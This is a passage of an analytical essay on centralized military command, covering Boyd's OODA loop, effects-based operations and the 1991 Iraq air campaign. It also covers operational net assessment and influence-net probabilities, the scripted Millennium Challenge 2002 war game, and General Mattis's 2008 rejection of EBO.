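The OODA loop describes a contest between two sides that both act on old and partly false information. A slow, centralized force can still win if its enemy is slower. For example, an army with a six-hour cycle looks slow beside one with a one-hour cycle, but it is fast beside one that takes twelve hours and acts on information that is only 6 percent current.

It can also slow the enemy down. Boyd advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's. In the example, jamming that lengthens the enemy's cycle from one hour to four cuts the share of information behind the enemy's actions that is still current from 79 to 40 percent. Deception works on orientation instead, because reports may arrive on time and still lead the enemy to the wrong conclusion. *Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption* quotes Boyd's aim of creating "many non-cooperative centers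 of gravity", which means breaking the opposing force into parts that no longer work together.

A quick decision brings no advantage until troops can carry it out. If a battalion's trucks need five hours to reach a new position, its commander gains little by changing the destination every hour, and may exhaust the drivers.

These points narrow the fourth step of the sceptic's argument, that a force which waits for its centre will act more slowly than its enemy and suffer for it. The step holds when the situation changes quickly, the centre is slower, and the enemy can exploit the delay. In other cases the delay may do little harm, or may even be worthwhile.

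### Criticisms and replies

Jim Storr, a British Army officer, argued in 2001 that real headquarters contain no OODA loops, because many decisions are in progress at once, at several levels, and they do not follow a neat sequence. Brown and Osinga reply that Boyd described many loops, layered one inside another. This is a fair answer to the charge that Boyd imagined an army with a single loop, but it doesn't fully answer Storr's other complaint, that it is "tenuous" to draw conclusions about the command of large formations from the design of aircraft.

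Osinga defends that step by pointing to Boyd's wide reading in military history and science, but concedes that Boyd used history selectively to support patterns he had already noticed in air combat. The science is no more reliable as proof. Boyd argued that a headquarters cut off from the outside world will sink into confusion, citing Gödel's theorem about formal mathematics, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics and the second law of thermodynamics, none of which describes how a headquarters works. The analyst James Hasik called such reasoning pseudoscience. That seems right about the proofs, though a headquarters that stops receiving outside reports will plainly make worse decisions.

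The historian Thomas Hughes attacked "the cult of the quick", the habit of valuing speed above judgment. Brown and Osinga answer that Boyd cared about relative tempo and wanted commanders to vary it, because an enemy can learn to anticipate even a very fast rhythm if it never changes. Osinga also accepts that rapid looping matters less in strategy, where states have more time and more ways to recover. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* similarly treats identifying the right problem as more important than deciding quickly, and proposes a strategic cycle that begins with discovery and design. *Speed versus Quickness* recalls a North Vietnamese saying that the Americans might control the clocks, but the North Vietnamese controlled the time.

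Replies like these show that Boyd's theory is more than a simple circle, but they also make it harder to test. Its defenders can blame a fast army's defeat on poor orientation and credit a slow army's victory to better timing, so the theory can explain every result afterwards but predicts very little. To test it, researchers would have to measure each side's tempo and understanding before the outcome was known, or run exercises in which similar teams differed only in how long they had to wait for decisions. Such exercises could show how much delay matters in a particular setting, but they would be a weaker test of Boyd's broader claims about fear, cohesion and collapse.

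The dispute over speed and judgment also applies to machines. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* prioritizes orientation and warns that AI trained on past data may narrow the range of interpretations a commander considers. Richard and colleagues add that AI agents that delegate tasks to one another raise the tempo and shorten the time between a failure and its consequences. A central system with a faulty picture of the enemy could then send the same mistake to every unit before anyone noticed.

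## How effects-based operations were meant to work

A headquarters that directs a war from the centre has to predict what its actions will do to the enemy. Effects-based operations (EBO) was an American attempt to make such predictions systematic. Planners start with the change they want in the enemy's condition or behaviour and work back to the actions they expect to cause it. To keep enemy fighters on the ground for three days, for example, they can crater the runway, burn the fuel or frighten the pilots instead of destroying the aircraft.

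The U.S. Air Force developed the idea of effects-based operations (EBO) while planning the 1991 war against Iraq. About ten years later, Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for developing new methods for all the American services, turned it into a long written procedure. Admirers of EBO usually cite the air campaign, while many of its critics were objecting to the procedure.

### Warden's five rings

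John Warden, an Air Force colonel, led a Pentagon planning cell called Checkmate. *The Assault on EBO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) traces EBO to his view of the enemy as a system held together by a few vital "centers of gravity", which an attacker should strike first. Warden drew this system as five concentric rings. *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (Riggins, 1995) lists them as leadership, organic essentials (such as electricity and refined oil), infrastructure, population and fielded forces.

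Armies traditionally fight from the outside in, because the enemy's forces stand between them and everything else. Warden wanted aircraft to fly over those forces and hit the inner rings, above all the leadership, so that the whole system stopped working. This assumes the outer rings depend heavily on the inner ones. An army that waits for orders from the capital should be easier to paralyse this way than one whose officers can keep acting on their commander's intent without new orders.

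A critic in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, accepts that Warden's thinking lay behind the 1991 campaign, but argues that the hope of a single decisive blow has led people to undervalue interdiction, the slower work of cutting an army off from its supplies.

### Planning the air campaign of 1991

David Deptula, then a lieutenant colonel who had been helping Warden's group, became the main planner of the air attacks on Iraq. His first attack plan had a column headed "effects". In *Effects-Based Operations* (2001), he explains the campaign by comparing Christmas lights wired in series, where the current has to pass through each bulb to reach the next, with lights wired in parallel, where it reaches them all at once.

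Earlier air forces had mostly attacked in series, working through radars, control centres, airfields and missile sites before reaching the targets they cared about most. This gave the enemy time to repair what it had lost first. Deptula wanted to attack all the important systems in parallel, faster than Iraq could repair them or find substitutes. The plan for the first 24 hours listed 152 targets, more than the American Eighth Air Force had hit in 1942 and 1943 combined.

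Guided bombs and stealth aircraft made this possible, because each target needed fewer aircraft. In one early raid near Basra, 41 conventional aircraft attacked a single target. Only eight carried bombs for the target, and the rest jammed radars, suppressed missile sites or watched for enemy fighters. At about the same time, 20 F-117 stealth bombers attacked 37 aimpoints elsewhere.

The planners still had too few F-117s to destroy everything. Iraq ran its air defences from underground bunkers called sector operations centres. The planners at first knew of two, and calculated that destroying each would take eight F-117s, so the pair would require all 16 then available. Intelligence staff later found there were four, each overseeing three to five smaller control centres.

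One of the planners then asked what they would do if a 2,000-pound bomb exploded at the other end of their own building. They might survive, but they would leave. The attack only had to stop the Iraqi controllers from working while other aircraft flew past, so it did not have to destroy the bunkers. The new plan sent at most two F-117 loads to each sector centre, so four centres needed no more than eight loads instead of the 32 required to destroy them. The planners could use the other aircraft elsewhere.

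Deptula's other main example is electricity. On 15 February 1991 an intelligence report concluded that the attacks on Iraq's power system had not met their objective, because some sites had not suffered the specified percentage of damage. But Baghdad had no power, and much of the rest of the country had little. The planners had already cut the strikes to the number needed to keep the power off. Some Iraqi managers had shut down their own plants to avoid having them bombed.

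In both examples, the planners saved effort by asking what result they needed, and they did not have to predict the whole war. Deptula concedes that intelligence about an enemy is never complete and that the enemy will try to counter each attack. He expected planners to watch the results and strike again where necessary.

### What the campaign achieved

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that promotes air power, Iraq's command network no longer existed by the first morning, and 38 days of bombing left so little resistance that a ground offensive finished the war in four days.

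*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a more mixed assessment. The auditors called the war perhaps the most successful the United States fought in the 20th century. They compared claims about the air campaign with damage reports, pilot interviews and the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large study that the Air Force commissioned.

| Target system | Immediate result | Wider result |
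|---|---|---|
| Air force | 290 of 724 aircraft destroyed; 121 fled to Iran | Almost no opposition from Iraqi aircraft after a few days |
| Electricity | Capacity fell from about 9,500 to about 1,000 megawatts | No evidence that the regime became less popular |
| Oil | Over 90% of refining capacity stopped | No significant effect on ground forces, which had large stocks |
| Roads to Kuwait | Capacity fell by about nine-tenths | Army short of some things but adequately supplied |
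| Leadership and communications | Over half of the assessed targets destroyed | Saddam Hussein could still direct his forces; extent of disruption unknown |
| Nuclear programme | Three sites badly or moderately damaged | Programme almost intact, because planners knew of under 15% of the sites |

The Iraqi air force is the best evidence for Deptula's idea. About 43 percent of its aircraft were intact in Iraq at the end of the war, yet they hardly interfered with the coalition. But the effect came more slowly than advocates suggest. GAO found that F-117s missed 40 percent of their air-defence targets on the first night, and that coalition losses to Iraq's linked air defences did not fall markedly until the fifth day. Guns and heat-seeking missiles remained dangerous at lower altitudes throughout the war.

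For the other systems, the campaign usually achieved the physical effect but often not the further result planners hoped for. Bombing cut the power supply, but nobody could show that people who lost electricity turned against Saddam Hussein. The regime did not collapse, and the coalition still needed a ground offensive. That offensive met a weakened army, but Iraqi prisoners described their units as weary before the bombing began, so it is hard to tell how much of the army's collapse the bombing caused.

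The attacks on electricity also went further than intended. The planners wanted pilots to hit transformers and switching equipment, which Iraq could repair fairly soon after the war. Many pilots hit the generators, perhaps because nobody had told them about this aim. If so, the planners made the mistake that a statement of intent is supposed to prevent.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of the auditors' review for suggesting that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had done no better than older, cheaper weapons. That dispute was about the value of particular weapons, which matters less here than whether the physical damage led to the wider results. The campaign still convinced the Air Force. Davis describes in *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War* how it became the template for later air operations over Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan.

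### From target planning to a model of the whole enemy

Joint Forces Command wanted to apply the idea to a whole country and to every kind of pressure the United States could exert. According to AFCEA's *Operation(al) Transformation*, David Ozolek, deputy director of the command's futures laboratory, said in 2001 that commanders would need an "absolutely detailed understanding of the enemy", much of it from other government departments. They would also need to measure precisely how each action affected the enemy.

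Allan Bacon, a Marine colonel working on new concepts, used an example to explain why the understanding had to be so detailed. American forces order a town to hand in 250 illegal weapons by Thursday morning, and when it fails to do so, they cut off its electricity on Friday. The power cut kills a foreign journalist's child who is on a respirator, and news of the death spreads around the world. A planner who had thought only about the weapons would not have foreseen this.

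US Joint Forces Command's solution was operational net assessment (ONA), a process and database for linking desired effects to the means of causing them. *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)*, a pamphlet the command published in 2004 to start a debate about military doctrine, describes the process. By then the command had been trying it out for several years, including in a large war game in 2002.

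ONA covered much more than the 1991 target lists. Its analysts were to study the enemy's political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems, and the links among them. Planners could then choose from diplomatic, informational, military and economic actions, so in principle a phone call from an ambassador might replace an air raid.

### Keeping the Straits of Hondo open

The pamphlet illustrates ONA with an invented country, Red, that might close the Straits of Hondo to ships. Before any crisis, the American commander for the region chooses a focus area, here Red and the waters around it, and a permanent planning team at the commander's headquarters starts to build the assessment.

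Next, in system-of-systems analysis (SoSA), analysts map Red's six systems as nodes and links. A node is a person, a place or a physical thing, such as Red's leader, a naval port or a power station. A link is a relationship between nodes, such as the port's reliance on the power station for electricity. The analysts look for nodes through which pressure would spread to the rest of the system. They also study how Red sees the United States, because Red's response depends partly on that view.

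The team then chooses the effects it wants. An ordinary plan might aim to keep the straits open to shipping and friendly forces. Under ONA, the team restates this aim as a description of the enemy's behaviour: "Red does not prevent shipping and friendly access through the Straits of Hondo." This wording makes the planners ask what could lead Red to act that way. If a crisis develops, they can divide the effect into narrower ones, namely that Red does not attack ships by air, does not attack them by sea and does not mine the straits.

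For each effect, the team picks the nodes that matter, an action against each node and the resources to carry it out. It also lists the side effects it can foresee. US Joint Forces Command mentions airfields, ports, Red's leader and the leaders of neutral countries as nodes for the mining problem. Part of the database might look like this, with invented details added:

| Node | Action | Resource | Possible side effect |
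|---|---|---|---|
| Port where minelayers load | Bomb the loading piers | Strike aircraft | Neutral merchant ships lose the use of the port |
| Airfield for mine-dropping aircraft | Crater the runway | Cruise missiles | Relief flights cannot land |
| Red's leader | Block Red's exports | Warships and sanctions | Countries that buy the exports turn against the coalition |
| Leader of a neutral neighbour | Ask the neighbour to press Red | Ambassador | The neighbour wants a favour in return |

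All four rows serve the same effect, which is to keep Red from mining the straits. When a crisis comes, planners update the database and combine rows into several courses of action. One might rely on the bombing, and another on sanctions and the neutral neighbour, with the aircraft held ready. The commander then chooses between them.

Building such a database is a lot of work. A set of 200 nodes has 19,900 pairs that might be linked. If only one pair in twenty matters, analysts still have about 1,000 links to study, and any of them may change while they work on the others. US Joint Forces Command estimated that a complete database might take up to a year to build.

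The last step is to find out whether the actions are working, which the command thought might be the hardest part of EBO. Photographs can show that the piers are gone. But if a week passes without mines, Red's leader may have given up the idea, be unable to carry it out, or be waiting for a better moment. The coalition can relax in the first case but not in the third. If it used bombs, sanctions and diplomacy together, it will also struggle to tell which worked, and so which to continue.

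People inside the project disagreed about how much prediction it required. Hodermarsky (2005), in *The Application of a System of Systems Analysis to Assessments*, describes leading the small team that became the command's SoSA cell. Hodermarsky's stated goal was to understand how the parts of a country's power fit together, "not precise prediction." Planners would then at least know where to expect side effects. This aim is more modest and achievable than Ozolek's detailed understanding of the enemy, but a commander choosing between bombing and sanctions also needs to know how likely the possible effects are.

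### Putting probabilities on the links

*Design of Adaptive Organizations for Effects Based Operations*, a report by Levis, Wagenhals and Liles on research for the US Navy, describes one formal tool for estimating those likelihoods, the timed influence net. The builder writes down statements that can be true or false, such as "Red's merchants press their leader to back down", and draws arrows from causes to results. Possible actions go at one end of the net and desired effects at the other.

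For each arrow, the builder judges how strongly the cause promotes or inhibits the effect, both when the cause is true and when it is false. Each effect also has a baseline probability, 0.5 by default, which applies when none of the causes in the model is at work. Delays on the arrows show how long each influence takes. The computer calculates how the probability of every effect changes over time.

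Suppose the coalition blocks Red's exports to stop Red from mining the straits. Planners estimate a 0.9 probability that the blockade will cut Red's trade sharply. If it does, they estimate a 0.7 probability that Red's merchants will press the leader to back down. If the merchants do, they estimate a 0.5 probability that the leader will agree. The probability that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32.

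Suppose each figure could be wrong by 0.1. If all three are too low, the true probability is 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. If all three are too high, it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.19. Small errors in three judgments can therefore make a large difference to the result, and a longer chain would depend on more judgments that could be wrong.

The planners can check the first figure against evidence. Shipping records show how much Red exports and by which routes, and the navy knows how many ships it can stop in a day. The other two figures are guesses about how people will behave. These merchants have not faced enough blockades for the planners to calculate how often they complain. The leader may not know what he will do until he has to decide, and may do the opposite if he learns what the coalition expects.

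Better surveillance would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the guesses about the merchants and the leader. Even if surveillance fixed the first figure at exactly 0.9, the range would narrow only from 0.19–0.48 to about 0.22–0.43.

The chain also omits the possibility that Red's leader will decide against mining the straits for some other reason. Suppose the probability of this is 0.2 whenever the merchants do not complain. The merchants complain with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so the total probability that Red does not mine the straits is 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 0.2, or about 0.39. Without the blockade, the merchants would have no reason to complain and the probability would be 0.2. The blockade therefore adds about 19 percentage points, and this is the gain to weigh against its drawbacks.

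An influence net makes similar calculations for every result in the model. A result with five causes has 2⁵, or 32, combinations of true and false causes, and few experts could give a sensible probability for each. Experts therefore judge only the individual arrows, and the software combines their answers using a rule of thumb.

Levis and colleagues built a net of 62 statements and 155 arrows about roadside bombs in an Iraqi province and used it to compare four situations. With only foreign interference, the probability of suppressing attacks on the northern road was 0.17. It rose to 0.31 with coalition patrols, surveillance and outside money, and to 0.67 when the coalition also trained Iraqi forces, ran information campaigns and arranged talks between factions. If Iraqi political and religious groups joined in governing the province, it reached 0.85. A version with delays suggested that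 the full effect would take nearly two years.

People who knew the region checked the statements, arrows and strengths. Their review could catch obvious mistakes, but it did not compare the model's results with what later happened in the province. Levis and colleagues liken such models to weather forecasts, which are useful though sometimes wrong, and do not call them predictive. But forecasters can correct their methods because they find out every day whether they were right, while planners see how a particular enemy responds to a particular campaign only once and never see what would have happened without it.

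The models can still improve a discussion. An officer who thinks the merchants have no influence can ask where the 0.7 came from, which is harder to do with a colleague's general confidence that sanctions will work. But the next headquarters may receive only the final 0.32 and treat it as a measurement.

Planners can also achieve the effect they wanted but end up further from their goal, because they misjudged whether the effect would help or hurt. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Adversary System Behavior in 4th Generation Warfare*, a staff college paper, Air Force major Young imagines two countries that both claim a group of islands. American planners want lasting peace in the region, so they try to get the country that has occupied one of the islands to open talks. But its people may see negotiation as weakness, which could bring down its government and unsettle the whole region. Or the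 two countries may settle their quarrel by uniting against the United States.

Shifting each probability by 0.1 would not reveal that kind of mistake, because the arrow itself points to the wrong result. Young thought Western armed forces put great effort into linking actions to effects, and too little into asking whether those effects would achieve the political aim. He wanted planners to use computers to explore and debate possibilities, and warned against accepting the output as the solution.

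The Iraqi electricity campaign had both kinds of link. A power grid is close to a closed system, meaning that its response to an action can be measured and largely predicted. Engineers can calculate what will happen when a substation fails, and pilots can see the lights go out. The idea that blackouts would turn Iraqis against their government was a guess, and the auditors found no evidence for it. This supports the fifth step of the sceptic's argument, that nobody can reliably predict how an enemy will respond, but mainly for links that depend on people's choices.

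### Why the planning moved towards the centre

Several features of ONA push EBO toward control by a single headquarters, although EBO does not explicitly require it. The commander of an air wing knows how to crater Red's runway but probably does not know that aid agencies need it next week or that an ambassador is close to a deal with Red's leader. Only a headquarters in touch with other government departments can compare a bombing raid with sanctions. As planners try to take more side effects into account, fewer people are in a position to approve an action.

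The analysts were scarce too. US Joint Forces Command expected each regional headquarters to have a small, highly specialized SoSA team, but was still unsure how many people the team needed or whether they should go with the force in a crisis. The database took a year to build, so a brigade could not make its own. Much of the evidence about what Red's leader was thinking would come from intercepted messages, agents and satellites, and that intelligence usually goes to the top of the chain of command.

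The resulting orders could also centralize command. In the 2002 war game, an Army corps tried replacing the normal operations order with an "effects tasking order". An order built from the database can easily become detailed command, because each entry names a node, an action and a resource. Under a mission order to keep Red's aircraft from mining the straits until Friday, the air wing would choose the method, whereas under a database entry to crater the runway with cruise missiles, headquarters has already chosen it.

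The command planned to spread the work through a shared network, on which staffs in different places would develop the plan together without waiting for each level to finish before the next began. This could have given junior headquarters more say and a clearer idea of the purpose. But helping to develop a plan would not in itself give them the authority to change it. The pamphlet also called execution the least developed part of the concept and left open how EBO would alter what units did once the fighting started.

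Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command's staff had turned his idea into a checklist with dozens of steps, and that EBO had become "too prescriptive and over-engineered". Two Air Force colonels, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, also blamed the command for tying a useful way of thinking to computer models that provided less predictability than promised. On this view, the added procedure, not the original idea, caused the centralization that General James Mattis complained of when he ended the command's use of EBO.

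Much of this is true. Anyone can ask what result an action is supposed to produce, as the captain at Mill Bridge did when she moved her company to the next crossing. Thinking about effects in this way is close to mission command, since both begin with the purpose. It requires no database and lets the person on the spot choose the method.

The 1991 campaign was centrally planned long before Joint Forces Command wrote its procedure for effects-based operations. A small group in Riyadh chose targets for aircraft and missiles from several services. Deptula praised the air commander for controlling the Navy's cruise missiles along with the bombers. The missiles could then keep up the pressure on Baghdad by day while F-117s attacked harder targets at night. He also thought the coalition had got away with letting one part of the force bypass the joint planning process only because it had so many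 spare aircraft. To attack 152 targets in a day without hitting some twice and missing others, somebody has to make a single plan.

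## How effects-based operations were tested and abandoned

Joint Forces Command ran the largest test of effects-based operations (EBO) in July and August 2002, in a war game called Millennium Challenge 2002. According to the command's own summary of the results, held by the Hoover Institution, the game involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. Real paratroopers and marines took part alongside ships, aircraft and units that existed only in linked computer simulations. Congress had ordered the experiment, which cost about $250 million.

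US Joint Forces Command used the term "rapid decisive operations" for short campaigns that rely on speed and better information. It hypothesized that the American forces of 2007 could carry out such operations against a determined enemy if a headquarters had an operational net assessment (ONA), the command's database on the enemy, and used effects-based operations with every kind of national power.

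The analysis plan for Millennium Challenge 2002 defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept being tested. It did not include rejection, which left little room for the results to count against the concept. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded the enemy side, quotes the plan in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). His report was secret until 2024, when the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington, announced its release.

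The American side, called Blue, had 350 players under an Army lieutenant general, B. B. Bell. The enemy side, Red, had 90. Controllers under Gary Luck, a retired general, ran the simulation, ruled on the results and could intervene to keep the game fair or to make sure every concept was tested. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account from all sides, using the command's 752-page final report and interviews with most of the senior officers.

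Van Riper already distrusted the command's ideas. He had also led the enemy in its previous game, Unified Vision 2001. The controllers told him then that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported EBO. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next game would be honest and unscripted. Before that game began, General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, said publicly that Red could win.

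### Red strikes first

Van Riper played a general who controlled the south of Red and a group of disputed islands in the Gulf. In his report, he explained why he attacked first. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, and its warships were already in the Gulf. A declaration from Blue and its regional partners gave him until 10:00 on 27 July to meet eight demands, and he expected the Americans to attack then. He had tried twice to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. When more amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, he saw no option but to strike.

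Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. The ships' defences could not track and shoot down so much at once. Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes". Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy".

### The argument over the ships

Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper's report separates ships destroyed from ships merely out of action, so "sunk" may be too strong for some. A retired naval officer judged the damage. He had spent 30 years in surface ships and had commanded a unit that taught crews to fight fires and control flooding. The controllers accepted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They listed several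 others as fully operational, though the officer had judged them to be out of action. According to Van Riper, the controllers worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

Kernan had the controllers refloat the fleet because the paratroopers and marines who were to carry out a real landing had interrupted their normal training and were available for only 36 hours. "I didn't have a lot of choice," he told Zenko. Bell's side applied what it had learned and repelled Red's later attacks.

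Refloating the ships was defensible, because if the game had ended after they sank, the command would have learned only one thing for its $250 million. The second attempt also showed that Blue could adapt. The restart became harder to justify once officials began to describe the final result as a success for the concept.

Some people have attributed Red's success to faults in the simulation. It had at least one, which nobody had noticed beforehand. The linked models did not let Blue's defensive missiles shoot down missiles that Red had launched from aircraft. The naval officer therefore judged the battle again without any hits from those missiles, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This correction favored Blue because it assumed that every air-launched missile would have missed, and it did not account for the defensive missiles Blue would have used to stop them.

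Other artificial features helped one side or the other. The controllers let Blue's forces deploy without interference in the seventeen days before play began, so the fleet started inside the Gulf. This kept Red from laying mines and harassing the ships on the way in, but it also put them within easy reach. A real admiral might have kept the carrier farther out. Later, Blue fired 67 more interceptors at ballistic missiles than it could have owned, even if the first 50 of a planned new type had arrived a year early. Van Riper concluded that nobody should draw lessons from the apparent success of Blue's missile defences. The same caution applies to the exact number of ships he sank.

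### Scripting after 29 July

From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landing, and the real troops were waiting. One message that day was an order for Red's air-defence crews to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes failed to destroy the radars, the controllers would turn them off. They also forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in the troops.

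Van Riper wanted to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland, which Red's strategy had assumed from the start. The director replied that this did not fit his character. When Red asked again on 1 August, the controllers said instead that Blue's response would have involved plans too secret for the game's security classification. Kernan told Van Riper that he had been playing out of character all along. Six days into the game, Van Riper gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

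The controllers also scripted parts of the game that were supposed to show what ONA could do. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander praised a planned raid on a terrorist group as evidence of ONA's value. But the intelligence for it had come from special-forces staff among the controllers, who later worked backwards to connect the raid to the database. Blue also hunted the general Van Riper had been playing, but its sensors could not find him, so from 5 August the controllers supplied his position every day until a raid killed him, as scheduled, on 9 August. When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four defended islands, the controllers had the troops on two of them surrender.

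Officials at first denied that anyone had fixed the result. An officer quoted by Dawn in 2002 said, correctly, that both sides had played under constraints. But Joint Forces Command later conceded in its final report that the controllers had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted" and that this guaranteed a Blue victory.

### What Blue did with its information

The days before the scripting are more useful for judging ONA. Blue had some of the information it needed to foresee the attack. An assessment dated 15 July reported that Red aircraft were training over water and inferred that Red was practising to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from land and air at nearly the same moment.

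The ONA database also described how Red gave its orders, and the controllers mentioned this again in the intelligence reports they wrote for Blue. Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept radio, mobile phones and satellite calls, so he used couriers for his most sensitive messages and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. He relied on mission orders and on officers who had known one another for a long time and needed few words. He called this "in command and out of control".

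Blue still appeared to rely on its usual technical methods of intercepting and disrupting communications. The analysts who calculated the results of Blue's attacks shared Blue's assumption that if it destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile phones and satellites, which Blue could listen to. They saw the mistake only after detailed briefings on Red's methods. They had pictured Red as another American headquarters, which might well have switched to satellites.

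In Boyd's terms, Blue had good observation and poor orientation. The database already contained what Blue needed to know, so more data would have helped little, but a better method of analysis might have helped a great deal. Blue needed a person or program to detect that couriers made the planned interceptions nearly useless, and then someone to persuade the commander to change the plan.

US Joint Forces Command nevertheless found that ONA had contributed to Blue's success by helping it understand the enemy more thoroughly. The command based this partly on a survey in which players said the database had helped them prepare for meetings, follow the situation and act faster, although their opinions of it varied. In September 2002, a few weeks after the game, the command sent the Joint Staff a proposal to adopt ONA, and a senior Pentagon council endorsed it in December 2003.

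Players can judge whether a database helped them prepare for a meeting, so the survey is fair evidence that ONA was a useful reference work. But because the controllers had decided who would win, players could not tell whether ONA helped them win, and the survey is almost no evidence for the hypothesis.

Van Riper reached the opposite conclusion and said he had seen little sign of EBO. Blue refused his offers to talk, bombed all three of the region's commercial radio and television stations, and attacked widely instead of picking out key nodes. On the night of 30 July, Blue acted to protect transport aircraft from Red's long-range air-defence missiles, which earlier attacks had already destroyed. In the simulation, this action deprived civilians of medical care, and some of them died. The command had promoted operational net assessment (ONA) as a way to foresee such side effects.

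But Van Riper could not see everything Blue did. Controllers told him afterwards that Blue had run many information campaigns, but their messages had never reached Red's players. He was also a party to the dispute, and Zenko thinks he set out to expose the weaknesses of the command's ideas, much as the command set out to confirm them.

### What the game can show

The opening strike surprised a headquarters that had ONA, good sensors and a written warning, but this doesn't show that ONA caused the surprise. No second headquarters fought the same battle without ONA, and a fleet so close to so many missiles might have suffered as badly under any planning method.

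The strike is also weaker evidence for decentralized command than it may seem. Van Riper planned and rehearsed a single attack by land, sea and air forces and chose when to launch it. His subordinates then carried it out without needing to hear from him. Red therefore combined central planning with loose control during execution, and the strike succeeded partly because one commander had coordinated it in advance.

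Events after 29 July can't show whether EBO works, because the outcome would have been the same with a good method or a bad one. They do show that the command, having staked its reputation on the concept, acted as both its promoter and its judge. Any organization that tests its own new planning system, including an AI system, may face the same temptation to judge it favorably.

Bell drew a more practical lesson and became a strong supporter of red teams, groups whose job is to think like the enemy. He estimates that he set up at least 20 of them in later posts.

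### Israel's war in Lebanon

Critics of EBO could soon cite a real war as evidence. In July 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid. Israel responded mainly with air strikes and sent in large ground forces only late in the war. After 34 days of fighting, Hezbollah was still firing rockets into Israel.

General James Mattis, by then the head of Joint Forces Command, discussed the war two years later in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008). He relied mostly on a study by Matt Matthews, a U.S. Army historian. According to Matthews, some Israeli officers had concluded from EBO that precise air attacks on an enemy's critical military systems could immobilize it completely, so Israel would need few or no ground troops. Israeli planners also defined success partly as creating a "consciousness of victory" on their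 own side and a "cognitive perception of defeat" in the enemy.

Orders in that language are hard for a brigade commander to follow. He knows what to do if he is told to take a ridge by noon so that Hezbollah cannot fire rockets from it, but it is much less clear how he should produce a perception of defeat, or how he would know that he had. Matthews found that subordinates interpreted such instructions differently. One critic he quotes said that thousands of officers who had to carry out the doctrine could not understand its terms.

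Mattis writes that several post-war assessments named too much reliance on EBO as a primary cause of Israel's failure. He cites Matthews, the Israeli scholar Avi Kober and the Winograd Commission, Israel's official inquiry. His evidence is narrower than it looks, because he quotes an analysis of the conflict, an Israeli general and a U.S. Army study, but according to his notes all three quotations come from Matthews.

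Israel had other problems that could have made its army do badly with any doctrine. Mattis mentions neglected campaign planning, command relationships and training for infantry, tanks and artillery to fight together. Matthews and Kober both point out that the army had spent years policing the Palestinian territories, which left it poorly prepared for a conventional battle. The Winograd Commission criticized Israel's leaders for going to war without choosing between a short, heavy blow from the air and a large ground operation.

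The confusing language also came from Systemic Operational Design, an Israeli planning method with its own vocabulary, which Israel's new doctrine drew on heavily. According to Gregor (2010), in *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations*, the U.S. Army at first promoted this method as an alternative to EBO. The war is good evidence against expecting air strikes to produce a political result without ground forces, and against issuing orders that officers cannot understand. It is much weaker evidence about ONA, which Israel was not testing.

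### The guidance of August 2008

Mattis ended his command's use of EBO on 14 August 2008, nine months after taking charge. In a two-page memorandum with five pages of guidance, he announced that Joint Forces Command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of EBO, ONA and system-of-systems analysis (SoSA), the analysis behind ONA.

He listed nine charges, several of which overlap. EBO assumed planners could predict more than they can, especially about leaders and societies, and required more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could obtain. It left out passion, imagination and willpower. It encouraged headquarters to centralize decisions and interfere in details, and it put the staff, rather than the commander, in charge of planning. It was also too prescriptive, used confusing terms and did not give subordinates clear and timely direction.

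The nine charges were not new, although Mattis presented the ban as the result of a thorough evaluation. His notes trace them to an Army notice on doctrine from February 2007 and slides from a Marine Corps conference in September 2005, at about the time he was running the Marine Corps command that develops new ways of fighting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, when Van Riper attacked EBO in an e-mail in 2005, Mattis replied that he disagreed with nothing in it. He had evidently made up his mind before he saw Joint Forces Command from the inside, though this does not make the charges wrong.

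Although General James Mattis rejected effects-based operations, he retained parts of the approach. He accepted that effects-based thinking works for targeting closed systems such as power grids, road networks and railways. He kept nodal analysis, the search for the points on which a system depends, for choosing targets. He also wanted officers to keep studying the history, politics and economy of the places where they fought, and to check regularly whether an operation was achieving its objectives.

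Mattis's guidance applied only to one command's training, doctrine development and support for military education. He told the staff to follow existing joint doctrine on the meaning of "effects". He had no authority to rewrite that doctrine, which belongs to all the services, although the Joint Staff quietly supported him. He explicitly excluded NATO's version of the idea, which he thought was different. The Army had already decided in 2007 that EBO had no place in its doctrine, while the Air Force kept EBO.

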